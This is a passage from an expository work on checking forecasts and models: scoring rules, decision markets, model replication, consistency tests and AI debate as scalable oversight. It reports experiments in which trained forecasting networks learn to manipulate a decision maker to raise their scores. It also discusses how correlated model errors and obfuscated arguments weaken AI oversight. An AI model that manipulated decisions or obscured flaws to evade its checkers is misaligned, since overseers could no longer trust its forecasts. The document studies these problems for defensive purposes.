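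The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, forecasters can again benefit from lying. Suppose both forecasters correctly put A's chance at 0.5, but the second wrongly believes B's chance is 0.6. A ministry that acts on the more favourable forecast will then pick B because of this mistake.

Hudson also proves the result for two forecasters when the ministry averages their forecasts, again assuming that both know the truth. In this example, the honest forecasts average 0.5 for A and 0.35 for B, so the ministry would pick A and the forecasters would tie. But if the first forecaster can guess the second's figures, she can report 0.1 for A, which lowers its average to 0.3. The ministry then picks B, so again nobody tests her false forecast about A. She can expect to finish 0.55 ahead because she is right about B. Hudson suggests further work on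 forecasters with different information.

The experiments so far are small. Hudson trained neural networks to forecast in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and set up the training so that a network could improve its score by influencing the choice of action. Without the zero-sum score, networks became more accurate about the actions the simulated decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all actions improved and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation a network had already learned.

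### Grading forecasts against other forecasts

None of these methods shows what would have happened under the rejected option. A ministry that wants to grade a forecast about that outcome directly needs something else to compare the forecast with, and it could use other forecasters' predictions.

In reciprocal scoring, a forecaster predicts the median forecast of a separate group answering the same question. If she cannot consult that group, her best guess may be the conclusion careful people would draw from the evidence. The ministry can grade her as soon as the group has finished, even if the question is about 2056 or about a policy nobody adopted.

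A self-resolving market scores forecasts against later or better-informed forecasts instead of the truth. A forecaster who expects later participants to discover what she knows therefore has a reason to report it now.

Both methods can reward forecasters for agreeing on an error. Suppose a ministry postponed surgery and wants to know how many patients would have died if it had not postponed it. All the forecasters have read a well-known estimate of 2,000. One of them finds a mistake in it and now believes the figure is 500. If she expects the others to miss the mistake, she will get a better grade by saying 2,000. Several forecasters could each find the same mistake and keep quiet.

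Large groups have a further problem, according to Della Penna's *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026). When an institution grades everyone against a shared record based on all their reports, and their information overlaps heavily, the reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows. In Della Penna's model, grading each person against a record that leaves out their own report keeps the reward from vanishing. It also prevents people from influencing the record used to grade them, but it does not correct a mistake that all the others share.

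A ministry can also test the same forecasters on questions whose answers later become known, though a good record on those may not mean they can predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to guide decisions. In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen if someone takes an action, such as whether a company's share price will rise if it hires a certain chief executive. If the company hires someone else, the organisers call off those bets. The company can use the prices as forecasts for each option when it chooses.

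The untested option causes another problem when there are many traders. In one common design, each trader can replace the market's current forecast and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market's forecast gives option 1 a chance of 0.8 and option 2 a chance of 0.3, and the company will pick the option with the higher chance. A trader believes the true chances are 0.8 and 0.75.

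If she corrects the second figure to 0.75, the company still picks option 1, and she earns nothing because she has not changed the forecast for option 1. If she raises it to 0.81 instead, the company picks option 2, and she can expect to profit because she moved a very wrong figure closer to the truth. Later traders who share her beliefs gain nothing by correcting her exaggeration, so it may remain in the price.

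Choosing at random does not by itself solve this. Chen and Kash describe a market that has correctly forecast 0.8 for one option and 0.7 for the other, where the company chooses each option with probability proportional to its forecast. Under a scoring rule that would reward a single expert for reporting honestly, the next trader does best by changing both forecasts to 0.75, which leaves the company no basis for choosing between the options.

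Dividing each trader's gain by the probability of the chosen option restores the incentive to forecast honestly, but also brings back the very large payments. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a market by trading securities, with the same payoffs on average. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the market creator's risk to a third party.

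Critics also object that a price can reflect what a decision is correlated with rather than what it causes. Suppose a new virus is equally likely to be mild or severe. If it is mild, the hospitals have an 80 per cent chance of coping if the schools stay open and a 90 per cent chance if they close. If it is severe, the chances are 20 and 30 per cent respectively. Closing schools raises the chance by ten percentage points in either case.

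Now suppose the government will learn privately whether the virus is severe, and traders expect it to close the schools only if the virus is severe. A bet on closure then counts only when the virus is severe, so its price is 30 per cent, while the price for keeping schools open is 80 per cent. Both prices are accurate, but anyone who took the difference as the effect of closing schools would wrongly conclude that closure does great harm. The program fitted to the 100 towns made the same mistake about nurses.

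Hanson replies that this bias arises when the people making the decision know something relevant that the traders don't. If the government had no private information and followed the market, the prices would be 60 per cent for closing and 50 for staying open, correctly showing the ten-point benefit. He therefore suggests letting insiders trade, so that their information enters the price before the decision, or making some decisions at random.

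This answers the objection in principle, but in practice a government would have to either let officials bet on its own policies or commit to ignoring what they know. A lottery avoids both, but only if the government is willing to carry out whichever option it draws.

### When the score trains a machine

A developer can use the same scores to train a forecasting program, by adjusting it after each forecast in whatever direction would have improved the score. The logarithmic score favours honest probabilities here too, because proper scoring doesn't depend on money. But the theorems only describe which forecasts would score best, and training may not produce them.

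Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained simulated forecasters to estimate how likely each of two urns was to be of the desired type after drawing coloured balls. When the program chose an urn partly at random and the score adjusted for this, the forecasters quickly learned to be accurate. When the program always chose the urn with the higher forecast, a single forecaster could score better by understating one urn's chances. Some learned to do this, but most still became accurate. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that this manipulation is hard to learn through small adjustments.

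When three forecasters reported in turn, the first learned to exaggerate and took most of the reward, but the others corrected the figures, so the final forecast was quite accurate. A ministry should not rely on this result, because manipulation emerged in Hudson's networks when the training accounted for their influence on the decision.

Training a program only on past cases prevents its forecasts from influencing the decisions, because they have already been made. But Hudson warns that a program trained this way might behave differently once its forecasts affect decisions, or might search for whichever forecast would get the best score.

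Unlike a person, a program can't go bankrupt when its score is multiplied by a hundred, but the multiplication makes training much noisier. If the program learns about an option only once in a hundred decisions, developers need at least a hundred times as many decisions to estimate its score as precisely. Boutilier's deduction could work if the developers know what else they are rewarding, such as users' approval of the advice, and can measure how much of that reward depends on the decision.

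Zero-sum scoring is easier to arrange because a developer can train two copies of one program against each other. Hudson is less worried about differences in information in that case. But grading the copies against each other's forecasts would be a poor substitute for grading them against an outcome, because both may have learned the same mistake.

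## Checking a model from outside: replication, rival models and consistency tests

The people who built a model are badly placed to find its mistakes because they tend to share the assumptions behind them. The usual remedy is to ask outsiders to check it. They can run the model again, change its inputs, compare it with a rival, or search its forecasts for contradictions, although they, like the builders, can't observe what a rejected policy would have done. Any of these checks can show that a forecast has little support, years before anyone could compare it with an outcome.

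### What the energy models added

In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, published *Energy in a Finite World*. The study had taken seven years, more than 140 scientists and about $6.5 million. Its most prominent results were two scenarios for the world's energy supply up to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low. Linked computer models produced the figures, from which the study's leaders drew conclusions they called robust, including a large expansion of nuclear power.

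Bill Keepin came to the institute that year to study the models and grew suspicious of them. He had the documentation, which listed the inputs, and the printouts of the final results. He treated the models as a black box and tried to work out the results from the inputs with a hand calculator (Keepin 1983, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*).

Coal was the simplest case. The analysts had entered a ceiling on annual coal mining in a region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan and Australia. In the high scenario this was 550 gigawatt-years of energy in 1980, 800 in 2000 and 1,000 from 2015. The models' results for coal mined were the same figures. For electricity, Keepin took the cheapest source up to its ceiling, then the next cheapest, and so on until he had met demand. His results matched the published scenario up to 2010 and stayed close to it afterwards.

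Keepin took electricity demand from the IIASA study, so his finding concerns only supply. In *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), he concluded that several of the main results were in effect already present in the input data, which passed through the models unchanged. He and the sociologist Brian Wynne brought the criticism to a wider audience in *Nature* the same year.

Keepin also examined the effect of small changes in the inputs. The study put the cost of electricity from ordinary reactors at $136 per kilowatt-year and from fast breeder reactors, which make new fuel as they run, at $143. The inputs for the same region assumed that cheap uranium would run out in 2005 and the cost of ordinary reactors would rise to $146. The supply model always used the cheapest option, so a 2 per cent cost advantage, projected a quarter of a century ahead, led it to build breeders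 as fast as the limits allowed from 2005 on.

Keepin calculated that, in the low scenario for North America, making nuclear power 16 per cent more expensive and allowing 7 per cent more coal would eliminate nuclear power by 2030. In the original scenario, nuclear power supplied 77 per cent of the region's electricity.

Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied for the study, which Häfele had led. They could run the supply model and tested Keepin's changes in about five minutes. With those changes, nuclear power shrank but did not disappear. They also found that his 7 per cent referred to the total amount of coal over 50 years. The change was larger than that figure suggests, because by 2030 his calculation needed a yearly limit almost 40 per cent higher than the original.

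Keepin had therefore drawn the wrong conclusion from his hand calculation on this point, and access to the program exposed the error. But the new run supports part of his case. With nuclear power 16 per cent more expensive and the coal limit 7 per cent higher, nuclear output in 2030 fell by two thirds, from 491 to 160 gigawatt-years. That result would have mattered to a government considering whether to order reactors.

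Häfele and Rogner also said they had never intended the models to forecast. The models kept a very large number of assumptions mutually consistent, so that an analyst could not, for example, assume the burning of coal that nobody could mine or ship. After specialists had painstakingly estimated the ceilings, the rest was indeed straightforward. This is a reasonable use of a model, but it means that the evidence for the scenarios is mostly the evidence for the ceilings and costs, and Keepin complained that the published study gave very little of that.

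Neither side had shown whether the scenarios would come true. Keepin calculated that the nuclear expansion would require a new 1,000-megawatt plant every four to six days for 50 years, or between 3,000 and 4,500 plants. With four years of that period left, the world has fewer than 500 working reactors. This shortfall counts against the scenarios as forecasts, but Keepin could not have known about it in 1983. His criticism would have been just as good if the world had built the reactors, because he had shown that the models added little support to the assumptions, which could still have turned out to be true.

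Schrattenholzer (1992) compared the scenarios with newer projections in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*. Such a comparison can show how expert opinion has changed, but it cannot replace checking the scenarios against what happened.

### Rerunning an epidemic

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a report on how different measures might slow the spread of Covid-19. It used CovidSim, a program that simulates individual people meeting at home, at work and at school. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling* (Horner and Symons, 2020) states that the program predicted about half a million deaths in the United Kingdom if nobody did anything, and that the team's results were decisive in the government's deliberations that spring. Because the country did act, this prediction can't be checked against what happened.

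Neil Ferguson, who led the team, had written the original program for influenza more than 13 years earlier and described it as thousands of lines of undocumented code. When the team released a tidied version, software engineers criticised it severely. Some users reported that two runs with the same settings and random numbers gave different results. This may not matter much if scientists average over many runs, but it makes coding errors harder to distinguish from random variation.

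Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at Cambridge, then ran the released program to see whether it would produce the report's figures. Most of his results were within 5 per cent of them. Later, a group of computational scientists from Amsterdam, London and Poznań obtained the original, unreleased version as well. They reproduced the report exactly, but only in one cloud computing environment and not on an ordinary Linux machine.

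These checks resolved one suspicion about the report, that nobody else could reproduce its numbers. They showed that the numbers came from this program with these settings, but not that the numbers were right. If a program counts every death twice, a second person who runs it will get the same doubled count.

Horner and Symons assessed the quality of the software. They had only the public archive, and they deliberately left the epidemiology aside. They compared the archive with the standards that engineers use for aircraft and car controls, and concluded that it fell short. They want funders to require such standards for any epidemic model that directly affects public policy. This would probably make errors rarer and easier to find, though a program that met every standard could still contain a wrong assumption about how people behave.

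Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, used the program to examine results that the report had not emphasised. They found that it would have forecast the first months well with a reproduction number of about 3.5, rather than the 2.4 that the report mostly used. The reproduction number here is the number of people each infected person infects at the start of the epidemic. They also found that, in the simulation, adding school closures to some other measures increased total deaths, because it postponed infections to a later and larger wave. A good match found afterwards is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand, because parameters can be adjusted to fit known figures. But the model could already have produced the result on schools in March, and a minister might have asked about it.

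### Which of 940 numbers matter

The group from Amsterdam, London and Poznań went on to do a sensitivity study, which involves varying a model's inputs within reasonable limits to see how much the results change. CovidSim had 940 input parameters, far too many to test in every combination. With advice from the Imperial team, the group varied 60 of them in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that seemed to matter. They then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

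Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two thirds in the second:

- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious
- the delay before people with symptoms isolated themselves
- how far social distancing reduced contacts

This greatly reduces what an overseer has to argue about. Someone who could never follow the program can still ask what evidence supports three numbers. But the result is only as reliable as the initial choice of which inputs to vary, because an input that the researchers hold fixed will never appear to matter.

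The 19 inputs varied by about 20 per cent around their averages (the standard deviation divided by the mean), while the forecast deaths varied by about 61 per cent in the first scenario and 39 per cent in the second. The program therefore roughly tripled the uncertainty in the first scenario and doubled it in the second. For the first scenario, the report had given a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The average over the new runs was nearly double that figure, and a few runs reached five or six times it.

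In the second scenario, a single run with the report's settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. Under the same policy, reasonable changes to the inputs could bring the total to 50,000 in less than 200 days. A minister who saw only the single run might have thought there was plenty of time.

Even so, the actual number of deaths did not fit well within the range of results in either scenario. The simulated epidemics started too late, and the range covered only uncertainty about the 19 inputs, not about the starting conditions or anything missing from the model. Readers can easily mistake a range of results from one model for the range of what could happen. The Imperial team had not claimed that its settings would match the coming months, and its main message, that the country would need several measures at once, did not depend on an exact number of deaths.

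### The West Coast railway

In August 2012, Britain's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over the West Coast main line from Virgin. Virgin challenged the decision in court. While preparing the department's defence, officials found serious errors in its calculations, and in October the government cancelled the competition.

The errors concerned a loan that each bidder's parent company had to promise in case the railway ran short of money. A riskier bid needed a larger loan. Officials calculated the size of the loan with a model that the department had developed for another purpose, and they treated the model's constant-price results as if they included inflation. That is a large error over a long contract, because with inflation of 3 per cent a year, £100 million in today's prices becomes about £156 million after 15 years. Officials also changed the loans at their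 own discretion, which the published rules did not allow.

The bidders had guidance on the loans but not the model, so they could not have found the mistake by repeating the calculation. Virgin could see that the process looked wrong, but the department looked again only after a legal challenge. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

The government asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the most senior official at the Treasury, to find out how departments checked their models. In his 2013 review, he counted more than 500 models on which important decisions depended. He recommended that each model have a named senior owner, and that departments publish lists of their models and confirm every year that they were checking them properly. The checks might range from tests by the developer to an audit by another organisation, depending on what was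 at stake.

The Treasury turned this into guidance, the *Aqua Book*, first published in 2015. It distinguishes verification, which is checking that a model is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that it suits the purpose it is being used for. Verification in this sense is much more modest than the proof of truth that Oreskes and her co-authors thought impossible for models of open systems. The department's model could have passed verification and still failed validation, because it was built for a different job. The guidance also calls for assurance by someone other than the analyst who did the work, and for analysts to tell decision-makers how uncertain the results are.

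Anyone who knew about the inflation error in the rail case would agree that it was an error, without waiting 15 years to see how the railway did. But competent people could disagree about CovidSim's social distancing assumption. For such assumptions, a ministry might prefer a second model from people who had not seen the first.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A majority of several models can be much more reliable than one of them. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

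3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 per cent. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the second and third models have added nothing but cost.

Engineers had hoped to guard against software errors by giving several teams the same specification and taking a vote among their programs' outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether the programs' errors would be independent. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence problem, each using radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs.

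Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent errors would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Students at different universities had made equivalent mistakes.

We can calculate from these results how much voting would have helped. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If we pick three programs at random and count the vote as lost whenever at least two fail, the vote fails on about 37 inputs in a million. With independent errors, it would have failed on about one. Voting would therefore have made failures 19 times rarer, a worthwhile improvement, but someone who assumed independence would have expected them to be more than 600 times rarer.

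Algirdas Avizienis, who had championed the method, and his colleagues objected that the students lacked experience and had not followed the strict procedures it requires. Critics also argued that the task was small, and that better testing would have removed many of the faults before any vote took place. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested whether one can assume independence, and that their experiment showed one can't. They also pointed out that supporters of the method had used students in their own experiments.

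This reply seems right about the assumption, but the critics have a better point about the numbers. Nobody should expect professional teams working on another problem to fail together exactly ten times as often as chance would suggest. The rate could be higher or lower, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

Separate teams fail together partly because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown this mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Suppose every model gets nine cases in ten right, and on the remaining tenth each is wrong half the time, independently of the others. Each is wrong on 5 per cent of all cases, as before. But on a hard case the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 50 per cent, so the majority is also wrong on 5 per cent of all cases. Voting is therefore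 no more accurate than using a single model, even though the models share no code and have never influenced one another.

### Models with a common ancestry

Climate modelling centres borrow parts of one another's code, and scientists who move between centres bring their methods with them. About two dozen climate models may therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

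A simple formula shows how quickly this happens when somebody averages the models' results. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.2, three models count as about two and 24 as about four. However many more one adds, they never count as more than five.

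In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2011) compared the errors 24 models made in simulating the recent climate and estimated that the 24 amounted to between 7.5 and 9 independent models. An exact number is hard to defend because it depends on which errors are compared, but the estimate is still a useful warning against treating each model that agrees as independent evidence.

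Rival models can share assumptions that are well established. All climate models, for example, conserve energy. Agreement between models is misleading when they share a doubtful assumption, as two epidemic models would if both assumed that everyone over 70 would stay at home.

The same problem is harder to deal with in AI models. Their developers train them on much of the same text, often with similar methods, and sometimes on the output of another company's model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, random choices among them would match a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors.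 So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

This last finding is worrying because a ministry that wants a second opinion on a model's answer will naturally go to another of the best models, and those seem the most likely to share the first one's mistakes. Part of the explanation may be that strong models get the easy questions right, so the mistakes that remain are on questions with a wrong answer that everybody finds tempting. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. It also found that an AI judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it.

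The models in these comparisons are no longer the strongest, so the exact figures may have changed. But there is little reason to assume that errors have become independent as companies have improved their models. A ministry can measure this for the models it uses by asking them a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often each is wrong and how often two are wrong together. A less accurate model may give the better second opinion if its errors are different. Like any track record, though, these results will not fully carry over to policy forecasts.

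Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If one model forecasts 500 deaths and another 5,000 under the same policy, the ministry knows that at least one is badly wrong, without waiting for an outcome or understanding how the models work. It can then ask which assumption accounts for the difference. When the models agree, it has no such clue about where to look for errors.

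### Contradictions within one forecaster

An overseer can find some errors without a second model by running a consistency test, in which it asks the same model several related questions. If the answers together break the rules of probability, then whatever happens in the world, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose a system gives a 30 per cent chance that a hospital will run out of beds in January and, in response to a separate query, a 25 per cent chance that it will run out in January or February. These estimates cannot both be right, because running out in January already counts as running out in January or February.

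The contradiction would cost the system money if it had to bet at its own prices. With tickets that pay £100 if the event happens in the stated period, a trader could sell the system a January ticket for £30 and buy a "January or February" ticket from it for £25. The trader would then be £5 ahead before anything had happened.

| What happens | Trader pays on the January ticket | Trader receives on the other ticket | Trader's total gain |
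|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital runs out in January | £100 | £100 | £5 |
| Hospital runs out in February only | £0 | £100 | £105 |
| Hospital does not run out | £0 | £0 | £5 |

The system loses at least £5 in every case, so even someone who knows nothing about hospitals can see that its forecasts need correcting. The test does not show whether the 30 or the 25 is wrong.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed consistency tests for AI systems whose answers people cannot easily judge. In the paper's experiments, a very strong chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, made forecasts in which a sporting record got worse in some years, although a record can only stand or improve. In a test on legal decisions, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers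 added a crime to his record.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures how inconsistent a forecaster's answers are. A program generates related questions, collects the forecaster's answers and calculates how much a trader could gain from the contradictions. For example, if the forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a trader could sell it a £60 ticket on each party that pays £100 if that party wins. The trader would collect £120 and pay out at most £100. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, as measured by their Brier scores on questions whose answers were known.

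A consistency score is useful because it is available at once, while the forecast questions may take years to settle. At present, a forecaster that contradicts itself probably makes other errors too. That link could weaken if developers start to train for consistency, because they could adjust the numbers until they fit together without adding any knowledge of the subjects being forecast, such as hospitals or elections.

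Consistency tests can also check forecasts about options that nobody will take, which few other checks can do. Suppose a system forecasts a 10 per cent chance of running out of beds if the hospital postpones routine surgery and a 40 per cent chance if it doesn't. Before anyone has decided, its forecast of the overall chance is 45 per cent. The overall chance must lie between 10 and 40 per cent, because it is an average of the other two, weighted by the probability of each decision. The overseer therefore knows that at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, even though the hospital will take only one of the two options.

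If the system corrects the overall figure to 25 per cent and puts the chance of postponement at 50 per cent, the contradiction disappears. It would also disappear if the system forecast 10 per cent in all three cases, which would mean that postponing surgery makes no difference. Both sets of forecasts pass the test, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether postponement is worth the trouble for the hospital. Even the first set might reflect only the circumstances in which hospitals tend to postpone surgery.

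A forecaster's predictions can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be wrong. The program whose output implied that nurses increased deaths could have passed all of these consistency tests. The IIASA models, according to their makers, were meant to keep the scenarios consistent.

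## Making a better-informed system's claims checkable

A consistency test can show that a system has made a mistake, but someone who wants to act on an answer needs a reason to think it is right. People can sometimes confirm an answer they could never have worked out themselves, if the system gives them something short to check.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

Suppose a hospital manager has to make 60 yes-or-no decisions about next month's rota, such as whether a certain surgeon works on the first weekend. The rota has to meet 250 conditions, each requiring at least one of three things to be true. There are 2⁶⁰ possible rotas, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need more than 36 years to try them all. But if a program produces a rota, the manager can check it against all 250 conditions in an afternoon, without knowing how the program found it.

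This kind of puzzle is called satisfiability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses it to introduce the problem of supervising a more capable system. Good programs are usually much faster than trying every combination, but no known method is fast on every such puzzle.

A report that no rota meets the conditions is harder for the manager to check, because there may be no short proof of it. Many claims about policy have the same problem. For example, "No cheaper plan would keep the hospital open" is a claim about every possible plan. A second system could help by looking for a cheaper plan that would keep the hospital open. The manager could check any plan it found, and a single one that worked would refute the claim.

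### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) built on this idea in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in short statements, with a human judge then deciding which gave the most true and useful information. Each system gains only when the other loses, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose a system, the claimant, reports that a million patient records contain 83,412 emergency admissions. A second system, the critic, disputes this, and the judge has time to read only one record. The claimant divides the records into two halves and gives a count for each, such as 41,200 and 42,212. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and the critic picks a half with a wrong count. The claimant then divides that half again. After 20 rounds a single record is left, and the judge reads it.

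If the original total was right, the claimant can give the right count at every step, and the critic will never find an error. Otherwise, the critic can trace the error to a record the claimant misreported. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate a judge has to inspect, and concludes that very little can be enough, even for complex tasks.

Most disputes do not divide so neatly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The claimant goes through the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a standard library. The claimant cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the computers in use have a different version.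 The judge then only has to look up the version number.

The main theoretical result concerns two classes of question, NP and PSPACE. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that someone can check in reasonable time, as with the rota. PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.) One PSPACE question is who wins from a given position in certain board games. To force a win, White needs a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on to the end. Nobody could write out all the possible games, but two perfect players can show who wins by playing one.

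Irving and his co-authors state that a judge limited to quick checks can decide any question in PSPACE by watching a debate, but only questions in NP by judging an answer directly. Nearly all specialists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge always gets the last step right. Perfect play may take more computing than any real machine could do. In a very small first experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third, which had to identify the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the third program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

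### A flaw that nobody can find

In the patient records example, the critic could tell which half contained the error, but it might not be able to do this with a more complicated argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in practice debates between people.

Suppose the claimant breaks a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps. One of them is wrong, but finding it would take centuries of computing. The critic may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong, and a random guess has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge learns little from the critic's failure, because a sound argument of 1,000 steps would look much the same.

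One solution is to require the claimant to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI can become far too long to write out when a person must be able to judge every step.

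Prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, changes the critic's task instead. The claimant (the "prover") splits the claim into parts, and the critic (the "estimator") estimates the probability that each part is true. The claimant must then choose a part and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

In the example, the critic can give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the conclusion is probably false. The critic can argue this without finding the flaw. The claimant doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that any of the 1,000 figures is badly wrong.

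The critic can use the same tactic against a sound argument of 1,000 steps. The claimant could prove that one step deserves 100 per cent instead of 99.9, but that would hardly change the overall probability. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. It rejects unstable arguments even when their conclusions are true. This seems a sensible way to err when people's judgments of the parts are imprecise.

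The July 2026 version corrects an error in the paper's main theorem. The error came from the original definition of stability. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody records how often proofs turn out to be wrong, and their complaint applies here too.

Four of the same researchers have since simplified the method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The critic can either dispute one part of the argument or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose everybody agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The claimant says that 66 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 do, so the claimant has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of picking a misreported paper, and a critic who picks ten different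 papers at random has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one.

If the claimant says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper would overturn the result, and the critic might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the critic wins by pointing this out.

Splitting a claim into 99 parts, then splitting each part the same way twice more, gives 970,299 claims at the lowest level. If the critic has a one in four chance of choosing correctly at each level, it has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim in each debate, so about 190 debates give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the earlier method guaranteed this only on average. They show that no method can do fundamentally better without assuming something about how people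 arrive at their judgments.

### Random checks without a critic

A ministry often has only one system and no critic to challenge it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* when a person can accept such a system's claim without knowing how the system works. They answer that each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the system responds.

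For example, when a system multiplies two large tables of numbers, a person can check the result with a short calculation that uses a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong result fails this test at least half the time, so its chance of passing five tests, each with a new random list, is at most one in 32.

A conference timetable is a more ordinary example. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker's free hours, and checks it against the timetable. If a tenth of the requirements are broken, 29 such checks leave less than a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem. If only one in 50 is broken, the organiser needs 149 random checks for the same assurance, and would do better to go through the requirements one by one.

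People also make mistakes when they check things. The method rejects a claim at the first failed check, so each additional check adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. If the organiser wrongly fails a good item once in a hundred times, a perfect timetable has a 25 per cent chance of rejection after 29 checks and a 78 per cent chance after 149. Smaller checks can be easier to get right, but Zhang and colleagues tested their method only with AI systems in both roles, so they did not measure how often people err.

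A policy forecast rarely comes with a check that has a known chance of exposing an error. For example, the claim that postponing surgery will save lives is not a list of requirements that a checker could sample at random.

### What the experiments have found

In early experiments, the benefit of debate depended heavily on whether the judge could see the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters read a story that the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that when AI judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in the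 earlier study probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judges lacked.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing from the judges but chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The study included 507 people in five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general subject.

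In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent (38 of 92 answers correct) to 57.6 per cent (53 of 92). This is good evidence that reading the debate helped, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and with so few people it could easily be off by ten points. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

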